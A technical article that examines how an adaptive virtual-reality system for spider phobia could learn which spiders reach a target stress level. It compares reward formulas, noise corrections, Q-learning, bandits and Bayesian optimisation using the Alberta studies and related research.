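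The stronger spider is closer to 7 as long as the midpoint between the two averages is below 7, so the midpoint has to be tested too. Here it is 6.5, half a point below the target, and its standard error is half that of the gap between the averages. Testing the midpoint therefore takes the same 8 trials per spider as testing which spider is stronger.

At 20 seconds a trial, the bell rewards need 62 trials, or nearly 21 minutes, and the readings need 16 trials, or a little over five minutes. Squared error is no better than the bell, at 32 trials per spider. Both reward curves are nearly flat around their peak, so going from 7 to 6 barely changes the reward, even though it changes the reading by a full standard deviation of the noise.

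An agent that sees only rewards can't tell apart two spiders that average 6 and 8, however many trials it runs, because both earn the same reward on average. If it sees the readings themselves, two for each spider would pass the same test. But even 16 trials is more than the 14 that one session with spiders allows, so an agent that compared spiders one pair at a time would still run out of time.

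### Learning the response before scoring it

The calculation suggests a different order, in which the agent learns the response function from the readings, predicts the reading each spider would produce, and only then computes how far that prediction is from the target. This order uses the data better, and the designer can still choose any of the scoring formulas.

It also lets the agent reason about spiders it has not shown. Suppose a small spider gives a reading of 5 and a large one gives 9. The two readings lie on either side of the target, so a medium spider is an obvious next choice. Both readings earn a reward of 0.75, so an agent that sees only the rewards has no reason to expect a medium spider to do better.

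*Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) makes the same point with a score of *y*², where the aim is to bring a response to zero. If the response is negative at one setting and positive at another, and changes smoothly, it must cross zero somewhere between them. In the paper's experiments, modelling the response first matched the standard methods' final quality with less than a quarter of the evaluations. But the paper assumed noise-free measurements, so the result doesn't show how large the saving would be with a skin sensor.

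*Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (Ye, Goli and colleagues, 2026) tests when the extra information matters. One test problem had six adjustable inputs, as the spider does, and a score of (*h* − 3)², the squared distance of a response *h* from a target of 3. With 45 evaluations each, the method that modelled *h* ended 99.6% closer to the best possible score than the method that modelled only the score. When the score was *h* or *h*³, there was no significant difference. Each of those scores corresponds to exactly one response, so seeing only the score loses no information, which the paper proves for a shared statistical model. The benefit was also much smaller when the method had to balance two aims at once. For (*h* − 3)², it was 1% and not significant.

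So the Alberta reward loses no information while every reading is below the target. If the agent knows that no spider so far has been too strong, a reward of 0.47 can only mean a reading of 4. But when the readings get near 7 and some land above it, which is when the agent most needs to know the direction, it can no longer tell from the reward whether a reading was too high or too low.

Modelling the score directly also has a technical drawback. Many methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting as a normal distribution. *Bayesian Target-Vector Optimization for Efficient Parameter Reconstruction* (2022) points out that squared errors don't follow a normal distribution, so a Gaussian process fitted to them allows for negative values, which are impossible. The readings themselves fit a normal distribution much better.

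Storing readings rather than rewards has another practical advantage in the spider study, because the target changes from 3 to 7 halfway through the session. A spider that gave a reading of 3 earned a reward of 1 before the change but would earn 0.12 after it. A table of rewards from the first half is therefore misleading in the second, while the readings would remain just as useful.

A simple model is enough for this. The agent could keep its table and store the average reading for each spider instead of the expected reward. It would learn more from each trial with a model that links similar spiders, but that model could be wrong, for example if it assumed that closeness always adds the same amount of fear.

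### Why the best-looking spider is partly lucky

Noise probably inflates the best score in a session, so the spider that got it may not be this patient's 7. Suppose the agent has shown fourteen different spiders once each, every one of them truly averages 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the system rounds readings to the nearest whole number, there is a 98% chance that at least one spider gets a 7 and the perfect reward of 1. If the patient sees that spider again several times, its new readings will still average about 6.

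*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. In its example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, three options are each worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of the paper's figures, confirmed that the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart. If one spider is far better than the rest, it will usually be chosen because it is better, not because of noise.

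When the aim is to reach a target, the luck makes the distance look too small. *Statistical optimization of expensive multi-response black-box functions* (2023) found that with noisy measurements, the true distance to the target was mostly larger than the observed one. In the example with fourteen spiders, the closest unrounded reading is on average about 0.14 points from the target, although the spider that produced it is actually a full point away.

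A spider that is much too strong can look like a good one by chance, and this is more likely if strong spiders have noisier readings. For example, a spider that truly averages 9 gives a rounded reading of 7 about 6% of the time if its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 12% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. Averaged over many trials, uneven noise counts against the strong spider, as the comparison of 4 with 3.25 showed, but it can favour the strong spider when each spider has had only one trial.

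According to *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022), always picking the highest observed value can do worse than the best method by an unlimited factor, even if the noise averages zero. Its remedy is to subtract from each value an amount that depends on how noisy that item is. Smith and Winkler similarly pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pull harder when the estimate is noisier. If the agent expects spiders of some kind to average 5 with a variance of 4 between them, and one of them gets a reading of 7, the adjusted estimate is 6.6 when the noise variance is 1 and 6.0 when it is 4. The agent should adjust the reading before computing its distance from the target.

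In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show that the right correction depends on its purpose. They simulated experiments that compare treatments and then adopt the winner. Plain averages worked best for choosing the winner. For predicting how well the winner would do later, they were fine only when the treatments differed a lot. When the treatments were similar, it was better to choose the winner on one part of the data and estimate its performance on another. Their basic setting assumes equal noise for all treatments, which may be why plain averages worked so well for choosing.

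A spider system serves both purposes. The agent can use its current estimates to decide what to show next, since a bad guess adds only one more trial. A therapist who wants to reuse a spider next week needs a new estimate. The simplest way to get one is to show that spider a few more times and ignore the readings that led to its selection.

### Averaging and repeat showings

Showing the same spider repeatedly makes its average reading less noisy, and four showings halve the standard deviation. This helps only if the agent averages the readings before squaring the distance from 7. With four readings, the expected squared distance is then 1 for the strong spider (variance 4) and 2.5 for the milder one (variance 1), so the strong spider, which is on target, now wins. An agent that averages rewards squares each distance first, so the expected scores stay at 4 and 3.25 however many times it shows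 each spider.

Repeat showings use up trials quickly, though. Fourteen trials are enough to show three spiders four times each, with two left over. Hoffer and colleagues recommend repeats where changing the setting is hard and measuring again is easy, as on a machine that takes hours to adjust. In virtual reality, showing a new spider takes the same 20 seconds as repeating an old one, and if the agent models the response, it learns almost as much from a similar spider as from a repeat. The person may also have grown used to a spider by its fourth appearance, in which case the four readings don't measure the same thing.

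Repeats could also show which spiders give noisy readings, but four readings give only a crude estimate. With normally distributed noise, a variance calculated from four readings is typically off by about 80%. Pooling the spiders to estimate one noise level for the mild ones and another for the strong ones would be better. In the forging example, Hoffer and colleagues likewise fitted a separate model to predict the variance at each setting.

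### Correcting the reward for noise

Another approach keeps the reward formula and tries to correct the observed rewards afterwards. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the noise with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward is observed as each possible value. If the matrix is known, the agent can invert it and replace each observed reward with a corrected value that equals the true reward on average.

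If a band reward is 1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, and the sensor reports the wrong one 20% of the time, the corrected rewards are 1.67 and −1.67. After a true hit, the agent receives 1.67 in 80% of trials and −1.67 in 20%, so the average is 1, the reward for a hit. The correction also increases variance. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor of 1/det(*C*)², where det(*C*) is the determinant of the matrix. This bound is about 2.8 for this sensor and 25 for one that is wrong 40% of the time.

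In this small example, the correction only stretches the scale, so the same spider ranks first with or without it. It can change the ranking when there are more than two possible rewards. In five Atari games, the correction raised average scores by 84.6% when the error rate was 10%. In a simpler game of balancing a pole on a cart, averaging the rewards without correcting them generally failed to produce the best policy.

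The method fits the spider system poorly. With eight possible rewards, the matrix has 56 probabilities to estimate. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing every combination of state and action many times and taking the most common reward for each as the true one. The spider system has 3,726 combinations, and a session visits at most fourteen. The method also requires the true reward for each combination to stay fixed, but that reward changes if the person's fear changes. It would not detect a sensor that is wrong in the same way every time, because the wrong reward would be the most common one.

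A more basic problem is that the matrix depends only on the true reward. A true 5 and a true 9 both have a reward of 0.75, so they share a row. If readings are noisier for strong spiders, a 9 produces more errors than a 5, and one row cannot describe both.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, relax several of these assumptions. Alongside the agent, they train a neural network to predict the whole distribution of observed rewards in each situation, without knowing the noise beforehand. Their methods had the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. They also note that predicting the average reward works only if the noise leaves the best policy unchanged, and noise that grows with intensity can break that condition. But training such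 a network takes far more data than one person can supply. Someone building a spider system would do better to deal with the noise in the readings themselves, before the distance formula removes the distinction between readings above and below the target.

### Penalising overshoot more heavily

If too much fear is worse than too little, the reward can penalize readings above the target more heavily, for example by multiplying their squared error by 4. With a target of 7, a reading of 10 then gets a penalty of 36, while a reading of 4 still gets a penalty of 9.

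When readings are noisy, this rule makes the agent aim below the target. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the spider with the lowest expected penalty has an average reading of about 6.45, not 7. If the standard deviation is 2, the best average is about 5.9. The safety margin grows with the noise, which seems reasonable for a frightened person, but the therapist should know that a request for 7 will on average produce something milder.

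The agent cannot tell from the heavier penalty which way it has missed, since a penalty of 4 may come from a reading of 5 or a reading of 8. The heavier penalty also gives single noisy readings more influence. A spider that truly averages 7 but happens to produce a 9 incurs a penalty of 16, and an agent with few trials may never try it again. Here too it helps to estimate the response first and apply the penalty to the prediction.

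An overshoot penalty also applies only after the person has seen the spider. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues warned in 2021 that their framework might cause excessive stress, and suggested adjusting the policy so that stress rises gradually. The reward alone cannot guarantee a gradual rise, because the agent has to show someone a spider to learn that it is too stressful. The penalty would also never apply to someone whose palm sweat never takes the reading above 4.4, however frightened they were. Preventing harm in these cases takes limits and stopping rules outside the reward.

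## Choosing a method that can learn in a few dozen trials

A session with spiders allows fourteen trials, and few people would sit through more than a few dozen. A method can learn from fewer trials if it builds in assumptions about the person, so the choice depends largely on which assumptions are safe to make.

Five methods cover most of the options. Fixed rules use formulas written in advance to turn each reading into content. A feedback controller adjusts one setting according to the gap between the reading and the target. A bandit tries the items on a fixed list and keeps an average result for each. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the readings so far and chooses the next item using the model's predictions and their uncertainty. Full reinforcement learning also estimates how each choice affects later rewards, so it can accept a poor result now to get a better one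 later.

| Method | Main assumption | Trials needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Everyone responds in the same way | None |
| Feedback controller | There is one setting, and its direction is known | About a dozen |
| Bandit | A short list contains a good item, and order doesn't matter | Several for each item |
| Bayesian optimisation | Similar content causes similar responses | About 20 with two settings and moderate noise |
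| Full reinforcement learning | The state records everything about the past that matters | Hundreds or more, unless a simulator supplies them |

### Rules, controllers and short lists

The comparison rules in the Alberta study need no learning. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues subtract the target from the reading, divide by 10, and use thresholds to turn the result into a value for each attribute. For example, a target of 7 and a reading of 4 give −0.3, for which the rules produce a medium-sized, hairy, red spider walking about at middle distance.

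With a target of 7, the lowest possible result is −0.7, when the reading is 0. But a jumping or very close spider requires a result below −0.7, and a large or black one requires a result below −0.8. As written, the rules therefore can't produce any of these features while the target is 7, however calm the person is. As the reading approaches 7, they produce a small, grey spider instead. In the team's own example, the rules make a spider jump at a reading of 5, so the software may have applied the thresholds differently. If it didn't, the rules were a weak baseline for judging the learning agent.

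A rule that responds only to the current gap often stops short of the target, because a small gap produces only a small push. The usual remedy, a proportional-integral controller, also responds to the sum of the gaps over time, so the push keeps growing as long as the gap remains.

*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used a controller to change people's mood. Participants chose 81 times between a sure amount and a gamble, and rated their mood after every two or three choices. The controller set the size of each surprise, which is how far a gamble's outcome lay above or below the gamble's average. It aimed for the top of the mood scale in the first 27 trials, the bottom in the next 27, and the top again in the last 27.

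With the controller, the average effect sizes for the three blocks were 0.92, −1.75 and 1.45 among 80 adults. Another 89 adults had a fixed schedule of good and bad surprises. Their effect sizes were 0.56, −1.42 and −0.55, so their mood did not recover in the last block. Part of the difference may be because the controller could set larger surprises than the 5 points used for most of the fixed ones. Still, the controller moved mood in the intended direction in all three blocks, with only 11 or 12 ratings in each.

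Its task was easy in two respects. It had only one setting to adjust, and the direction of that setting's effect was hardly in doubt, since people generally feel better after winning more than they expected. The targets were also at the ends of the scale, where overshoot is impossible. Kumar, Wülfing and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks*, likewise suggest that a predefined controller can succeed when the relation between input and output is known, and cite a case where it was nearly linear.

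A spider has six settings, and for some of them it is uncertain which direction a given person will find more frightening. A designer could still use a controller by ranking a few dozen spiders from mild to frightening and letting the controller move up and down the ranking. This would work for people whose fears roughly follow that order, but for anyone else the controller would have the same weakness as the fixed rules.

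A bandit doesn't need the ladder, but its list has to be short. If a therapist picks four spiders, twelve trials show each one three times. With noise of one point, two averages would have to differ by about 1.6 points to stand out from chance. A bandit could therefore tell a 4 from a 7 in one session, but probably not a 6 from a 7.

### What a table can learn in fourteen trials

The method behind the Alberta agent's table is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. After each trial, the agent updates a single entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is its estimate for taking action *a* at spider *s*:

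new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new spider, and max *Q*(*s*′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate *α* sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount *γ* sets how heavily later rewards count.

In the team's example with a target of 7, we can set *α* to 0.5, *γ* to 0.9 and every initial entry to 0. At spider [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1], the agent increases the amount of movement and receives a reward of 0.93. The entry for that action becomes 0.5 × (0.93 + 0.9 × 0), or about 0.47. At the new spider, [1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1], the agent adds jumping and receives a reward of 1, so the entry for jumping becomes 0.5.

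The first entry will reflect the second success only if the agent returns to [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1] and increases the movement again. The term max *Q*(*s*′) is then 0.5 instead of 0, and the entry rises to about 0.92. Information about a good spider therefore moves back through the table one step per visit.

Each entry in the table covers one change to one particular spider, such as increasing its movement, and has no effect on the entries for other spiders, however similar. The table therefore can't record that more movement frightens this person in general, although Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues present the example as evidence that the agent learns which attributes affect the person most. If the agent had not shown spider [1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1] before, every action for that spider still had its starting value, so the choice to add jumping was a guess.

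The team chose a table because 486 spiders are few enough for a computer to handle easily, but they are a lot for one person to respond to. Fourteen trials can change less than 0.4% of the table's 3,726 entries, and ten such sessions with the same person would still leave more than 96% untouched.

The table also makes the agent learn more values than it needs to. The reward depends on which spider appears, and there are only 486 possible spiders. But the agent can reach the medium-sized, hairy, red spider walking at middle distance from eleven neighbouring spiders, and it has to learn the value of each of those eleven moves separately. The result of each move is predictable, since increasing the size of a small spider always gives a medium one, so only the person's response is uncertain.

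### One hundred simulated people

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues first tested the method in 2021 on the 100 simulated people described earlier. They drew each person's six weights at random, using averages and spreads from Lindner's survey. For each person, they tried every target from 1 to 9, starting from the mildest, the average and the most frightening spider. They repeated each combination ten times, which made 27,000 runs per method. A run ended when a spider hit the target or after 100 steps.

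Q-learning was compared with three search methods. Random search changes one attribute at random each time. Greedy search tries all the neighbours of the current spider and moves to the best. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of ten spiders and combines the attributes of the better ones. Q-learning was tested in two versions, one with random starting values in its value table and one with zeros. The table below gives the results for runs that start from the mildest spider, as the human sessions do. Each cell gives the average number of spiders shown, with the success rate in brackets.

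| Target | Random search | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Q-learning, random values | Q-learning, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5.3 (99%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.9 (100%) | 6.2 (99%) | 4.0 (100%) |
| 4 to 6 | 11.2 (100%) | 22.0 (99%) | 25.3 (100%) | 8.4 (100%) | 11.4 (98%) |
| 7 to 9 | 39.9 (82%) | 37.4 (63%) | 49.1 (100%) | 33.1 (90%) | 29.0 (53%) |

One of the two versions of Q-learning needed the fewest spiders in every row, but its lead over random search was modest. For the high targets, the version with random values needed 33 spiders and random search needed 40. At 20 seconds each, 33 spiders take 11 minutes, but the human session leaves time for only seven at the high target.

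The figure of 29.0 is misleading because the averages include only successful runs, and this version failed almost half the time. The researchers did not count it as the best result because they required a success rate of at least 75%. If every failed run counts as 100 spiders, the average rises to about 62, compared with 51 for random search and 40 for Q-learning with random values.

The starting spider mattered more than the algorithm. Starting from the most frightening spider, every method except the greedy search and the genetic algorithm reached the high targets in about five spiders. This doesn't help in therapy, where treatment usually begins with something mild.

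The update rule may explain why the version that started with zeros failed so often. With a target of 7, every reading of 3 or more earns a positive reward. Suppose the agent strengthens a spider and gets a reading of 4, then undoes the change and gets a 3. Both actions now have positive estimates, while all the untried ones still have 0, so the agent repeats the two actions, and each repetition raises their estimates. It goes back and forth between a 3 and a 4 until a random action, which it takes about one time in twenty, breaks the loop. Random starting values probably help because some untried actions then look better than the ones in the loop.

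With a target of 3, as in the first half of the human session, every reading from 0 to 7 earns a positive reward. An agent whose table starts at zero could fall into such a loop within the first few trials.

### Telling the agent about the target

Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, use a reward that avoids this weakness. Their agent edits game levels, and its reward is the distance to the target before the change minus the distance after it. If a spider agent used this reward with a target of 7, going from a reading of 4 to 6 would earn 2 points and going back would lose 2, so a loop would earn nothing overall. The drawback is extra noise, because each reward contains the errors of two readings. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

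Earle and colleagues designed one agent to serve many targets, whereas normally a new target means a new reward and the agent has to train again. Their agent receives an extra input for each feature the user wants to control, such as the length of the path through a maze. The input is 1 if the feature should increase, −1 if it should decrease, and 0 if it is on target. The targets vary during training, so the agent learns how to respond to each value. *IPCGRL* (2025) extends this kind of control to written instructions, such as a request for a short path.

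The spider agent needs something similar because its state leaves out the target, which rises halfway through the session. A spider that produces a reading of 5 is too strong in the first half and too weak in the second, but the agent uses the same table entries for both halves. The state should also include the current reading, because the same spider may produce a 5 early on and a 3 later, which can change the right action. An input that shows whether the reading is below, on or above the target accounts for changes in both.

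Adding this input to the six attributes would triple the table to 11,178 entries. A designer could instead keep only the direction. With three directions and twelve possible changes, the table would have 36 entries. If the agent learned that more movement raises a reading that is too low, it could apply this to every other spider, even after the target changed. This smaller table would miss any effects that depend on combinations of attributes, and 36 entries are still a lot for fourteen trials. But the agent would have a chance of using what it learned.

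Earle and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million frames. Their results support the choice of inputs, but a spider system could train on that scale only if most of its training used simulated people.

### Fitting the response

The simulated people in the 2021 study were much easier to learn than the number of spiders shown suggests. Each person's stress is a weighted sum of six attributes with no noise, so six weights describe the person completely. An agent that knew this could start with the mildest spider, whose stress score is 0, and raise each attribute by one step in turn, learning one weight from each increase in stress. After six new spiders, it could calculate the stress caused by each of the 486.

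For the example person whose formula begins with 1.37, the sixth of these spiders has every attribute at 1 and scores 5.5. The agent can calculate that one more step of locomotion will raise the score to 6.8, which rounds to 7, so it reaches a target of 7 with the seventh spider. A target of 9 takes nine spiders. If the readings were rounded, the weights would be less exact and the agent might need a few more spiders, but still far fewer than 33. The simulation shows that Q-learning can beat some general search methods, but not that this problem needed Q-learning or a general search method.

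Real readings are noisy, so six trials would not be enough. A standard statistical design uses twelve spiders, with each attribute at its lowest value in six of them and its highest in the other six. If the attributes' effects add up and the noise is one point, the fitted model can predict the average reading for any of the 486 spiders with a standard error between 0.4 and 0.8. But this design switches abruptly between mild and very frightening spiders. Increasing the attributes gradually is gentler on the person but gives less precise weights, because successive spiders are similar and the attributes rise together over time.

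The effects of the attributes may also not simply add up. A Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, makes the weaker assumption that similar spiders produce similar readings. A common version sets the expected correlation between two spiders to exp(−*d*² / 2*l*²), where *d* is the distance between them and *l* is a length scale that the designer chooses or estimates. With a length scale of two steps, the correlation is 0.88 between spiders that differ by one step and 0.07 between the mildest and most frightening spiders. Each reading therefore changes the predictions for many spiders.

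Lorenz, Monti and colleagues (2016), in *The Automatic Neuroscientist*, tried this method on people in a brain scanner, with a budget close to Alberta's. They searched 361 combinations of video and sound for the one that would most activate a visual area of the brain while activating a hearing area as little as possible. Each trial took 20 seconds, half of it a blank screen. The first five combinations were random. The program chose each later one for having the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it was predicted to beat the best result so far. A run ended after 19 trials, or 6.3 minutes.

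Previous research suggested that the best combination would be the clearest video with no sound. With data from all the runs, the program's estimates for the five participants were on average 1.5 steps from that combination on a 19-by-19 grid. Each person's estimate came closest by the end of the first run or during the second. Further runs helped little and made one person's estimate worse, perhaps because people were tired or used to the stimuli by then.

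The method's success depends heavily on noise. In Lorenz and colleagues' simulations, 12 to 20 trials were enough when the ratio of the average signal to the standard deviation of the noise was at least 0.8. At a ratio of 0.3, the estimate was still about three grid steps off after 50 trials, and at 0.1 the method failed.

The team had also tried a simpler method on a grid of 100 combinations. It compared pairs of stimuli and moved towards the better one, and it found the expected optimum within ten minutes in 11 of 14 runs. That may be enough for someone who wants only one good stimulus. But the method doesn't retain earlier comparisons, so a single bad reading can more easily send it in the wrong direction. It also can't predict responses to other stimuli, and a therapist who plans to change the target would need those predictions.

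The task would be harder in some ways for a spider system. It has six settings instead of two, and Lorenz and colleagues had data from the first study to set the length scale and noise level. They were also looking for a maximum. To aim for a 7 instead, the program can use the same model to choose the spider whose reading is most likely to be close to 7.

Reducing the number of settings would help. *Dissociating frontoparietal brain networks with neuroadaptive Bayesian optimization* arranged 16 cognitive tasks on a two-dimensional map by how likely each was to involve two brain networks, then searched the map instead of the list. A designer could place spiders on a similar map, with movement on one axis and appearance on the other, since Lindner's survey already groups the attributes that way. The map would hide some differences between people, but the agent could explore it in a session.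 The open-source toolbox *AutoNeuro* supports brain-scanning experiments that adapt to the participant during the scan.

### Q-learning with fewer choices

Smoothing a table of estimated values also lets a reward for one option update the estimates for similar options. *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with ten people in a scanner at University Medicine Essen. An agent controlled the contrast and frequency of a flickering checkerboard to maximise activity in the primary visual cortex. It used soft Q-learning, which chooses each option with a probability that rises with its estimated value. Each person did two runs, and each trial had 5 seconds of flicker and 11 seconds of rest.

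By the 35th trial, all 20 runs had settled on the highest contrast, but they did not agree on frequency. For six of the ten people, the two runs ended at different frequencies, and for five of those six, at opposite ends of the range. Across all 20 runs, 11 ended at the highest frequency, eight at the lowest and one in the middle. Runs paired at random from this split would also disagree more than half the time, so the results are no evidence that the agent found a personal preference. The reported average preference was 18 Hz, with a spread of 10 Hz, but few runs seem to have ended near that average.

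So 35 trials were enough to find a strong effect that was similar for everyone, but probably too few to find a weaker one that might differ between people. A spider agent with a similar number of trials might learn that jumping frightens someone, which most designers would have guessed, and still get the colour wrong.

Even 400 trials can be too few. *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS* (Humaidan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Q-learning to choose when to deliver magnetic pulses to the brain. A pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle respond, and the response is larger at some phases of a brain rhythm than at others. The agent used a neural network instead of a table and chose among eight phases. With a pulse pair every two or three seconds, 400 trials take about 17 minutes.

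When the aim was a larger response, the learned phase produced one and random phases did not. When the aim was a smaller response, the result was not significantly below the baseline. For the participants who returned for a second session with the same aim, the agent never settled on the same phase as before. Humaidan and colleagues think this suggests that the best phase changes between sessions. The agent could also have been partly following noise, since choosing at random from eight phases would produce a match only one time in eight.

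The team gave the agent a memory so that it could follow changes within a session. But they had too little training data to use the full policy, so they tested only the phase the agent had chosen most often.

This was close to a bandit problem, because there were only eight options and the setup didn't model any effect of one pulse on the next. *Closed-Loop phase selection in EEG-TMS using Bayesian Optimization* (2024) applied a fitted model to the same choice of phase and reported better predictions within a few trials. Humaidan and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation can work for this kind of tuning, but they chose reinforcement learning because they want to control several features of brain activity later. That is a reasonable long-term plan, though it doesn't make reinforcement learning the quicker method for one feature.

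### When earlier content matters

Full reinforcement learning is worth using when a choice has important effects on later trials and nobody can describe those effects beforehand. Kumar and colleagues studied delayed effects in networks of rat neurons grown in a dish, which fire in spontaneous bursts and then recover. Every half second, an agent chose whether to wait or send an electrical pulse. A pulse soon after a burst gets a weak response and a later pulse gets a stronger one, but if the agent waits too long, the next burst starts before it can stimulate.

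Waiting earns no immediate reward, so its value comes entirely from later rewards, which Q-learning is designed to estimate. The number of spikes evoked per spontaneous burst rose in 90% of sessions after learning. But the learned policy amounts to one waiting time for each network, and a bandit choosing from a list of waiting times could also have searched for it.

Early outcomes may affect a person's mood for the rest of a session, although recent surprises still matter. Keren and colleagues found that they could predict mood ratings better by assuming that people form expectations from all their earlier outcomes, instead of only from the current gamble. A method that treats every trial separately can't use this history, and the agent might have to learn how the order of good and bad events affects mood.

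With spiders, earlier content matters in two ways. First, the agent may change only one attribute by one step, so the current spider limits which ones can come next. The agent doesn't have to learn this rule, because the designer wrote it, and a program with a fitted response model can work out the shortest route to a chosen spider. Second, habituation makes the order matter, and the size of this effect is unknown. A designer can often deal with that by including the number of earlier trials in the response model, which adds one or two unknown numbers and still allows Bayesian optimisation.

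A simple term like that may not be enough. After seeing a spider jump early in the session, one patient might find every motionless spider more frightening, while another might be relieved that the worst is over. If such effects are large and differ between people, the agent should plan whole sequences, and it will need a realistic simulator or data from a great many sessions to learn how.

The current Alberta agent could not learn these effects even with unlimited trials. Its state records only the spider on display, so the first jumping spider and the fifth produce the same state. Adding just one yes-or-no entry for whether the person has already seen a spider jump would double the size of the table.

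## Allowing for differences between people

For each participant in the Alberta study, the agent started with no information about how people respond to spiders, even though the researchers had readings from 21 other people by the time they reached the last one. An agent can start afresh with each person, start from the average of earlier people, or assign the person to a type, such as people who fear movement, and use what worked for that type. It can also start from the average and adjust as the person's own readings come in, which statisticians call partial pooling. The best choice depends on how much people differ, which is less certain for spiders than it looks.

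### Do people fear different spiders?

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues took the spider that produced each participant's highest reading and used the K-means algorithm to sort these spiders by similarity into eight groups. The largest group had four participants and the smallest had one. Spiders from a participant's own group produced a top reading of just under 8 on average, compared with just under 5 for spiders from the other groups. The researchers concluded that people fear different spiders and that the system has to adapt to each person.

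Part of that gap results from the grouping itself, because each participant was assigned to a group by their highest reading. Similarly, if you grouped 22 people by the weekday on which their pulse was fastest last week, everyone's pulse would peak on their group's day, even if the weekday had no effect on pulse.

Chance alone could produce a gap of this kind. If everyone responded identically, every spider averaged 5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 14 readings would average about 6.7, and the higher of two readings from another group about 5.6. That is a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap in the study was about three points, so noise of this size does not explain all of it.

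The order in which participants saw the spiders may explain much of the rest. Each session began with the mildest spider and changed one attribute at a time, and readings were generally higher in the second half. A participant's strongest spider therefore probably came late, next to others that resembled it, while many spiders from other groups came early, when the spiders were still mild. The agent's early choices were also largely random, so participants saw different sequences. Two people with identical fears could see different spiders, one large and hairy and the other close and fast, both get a reading of 8, and be put in different groups. No participant saw more than 27 of the 486 spiders over the two sessions.

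Despite their differences, 19 of the 22 participants belong to groups whose typical spider jumps. The participants split almost evenly across the three levels of movement (7, 8 and 7) and of closeness (8, 6 and 8), which could mean that tastes vary widely or that these attributes hardly matter to anyone. Only three participants are in groups whose typical spider is black, but black is two steps from the starting colour, so many people may never have seen a black spider.

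People probably do differ, and the questionnaire gives some independent evidence of this. When asked which features of insects or bugs scared them more, 13 participants mentioned movement, eight size, five hairiness and five jumping. But we can't tell from the readings how much people differ.

Repeat showings would test whether people really differ in which spiders frighten them most. The researchers could take each participant's strongest spider and the strongest spider of one other participant, and show both four times in shuffled order, which takes 160 seconds. If each spider is also shown to exactly one other participant, a spider that frightens everyone raises both averages equally and can't create a gap. If the noise in a single response has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.71 for one person and 0.15 when averaged over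 22 people. A true gap of three points would be obvious, and if the gap disappeared, the original pattern must have come from luck or timing.

### How far to trust the average

The same repeats would also provide an estimate of how much people vary, which partial pooling requires. For example, suppose that earlier people's readings were on average 2 points higher for a jumping spider than for a walking one, and that this difference had a variance of 1 between people. A new person sees one of each, and their reading is 1 point *lower* for the jumping spider. They may have found it funny, or the sensor may have been off. If each reading has a noise variance of 1, the difference between the two readings has a noise variance of 2.

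The best compromise is

estimate = group average + *k* × (own average − group average)

with *k* = *V* / (*V* + 2/*n*), where *V* is the variance between people and *n* is the number of comparisons this person has provided. After one comparison, *k* is 1/3 and the estimate is 2 + (−3)/3, or 1. The agent still expects jumping to frighten this person, but less than it frightens most people. If the person's average is still −1 after four comparisons, the estimate falls to 0, and after ten it is −0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the correction for a lucky reading, with other people supplying the expected value.

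The expected squared error of each approach, averaged over many new people, is:

| Comparisons | Start afresh | Group average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Fourteen trials give at most seven comparisons for six attributes. A session therefore falls near the top of the table, where ignoring other people's data is the worst choice or tied for worst. After ten comparisons, starting afresh with each person is nearly as good as pooling.

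The estimate after the first comparison depends on *V*. It is 1.67 if people hardly differ and *V* is 0.25, and 0 if they differ a lot and *V* is 4. If the designer guesses *V* too low, the agent will be slow to adjust to an unusual person.

*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) uses data to estimate how much users differ. Its agent decides when a phone should suggest physical activity. The agent uses features such as the time of day and the user's location to predict how many steps the user will take, and the weight of each feature is a population value plus a personal deviation. Once a week, the program re-estimates how much users differ. In the paper's two-user example, both users' estimates approach a single shared one as the variance between users falls to zero. As the variance grows, each estimate comes to depend only on that user's own data.

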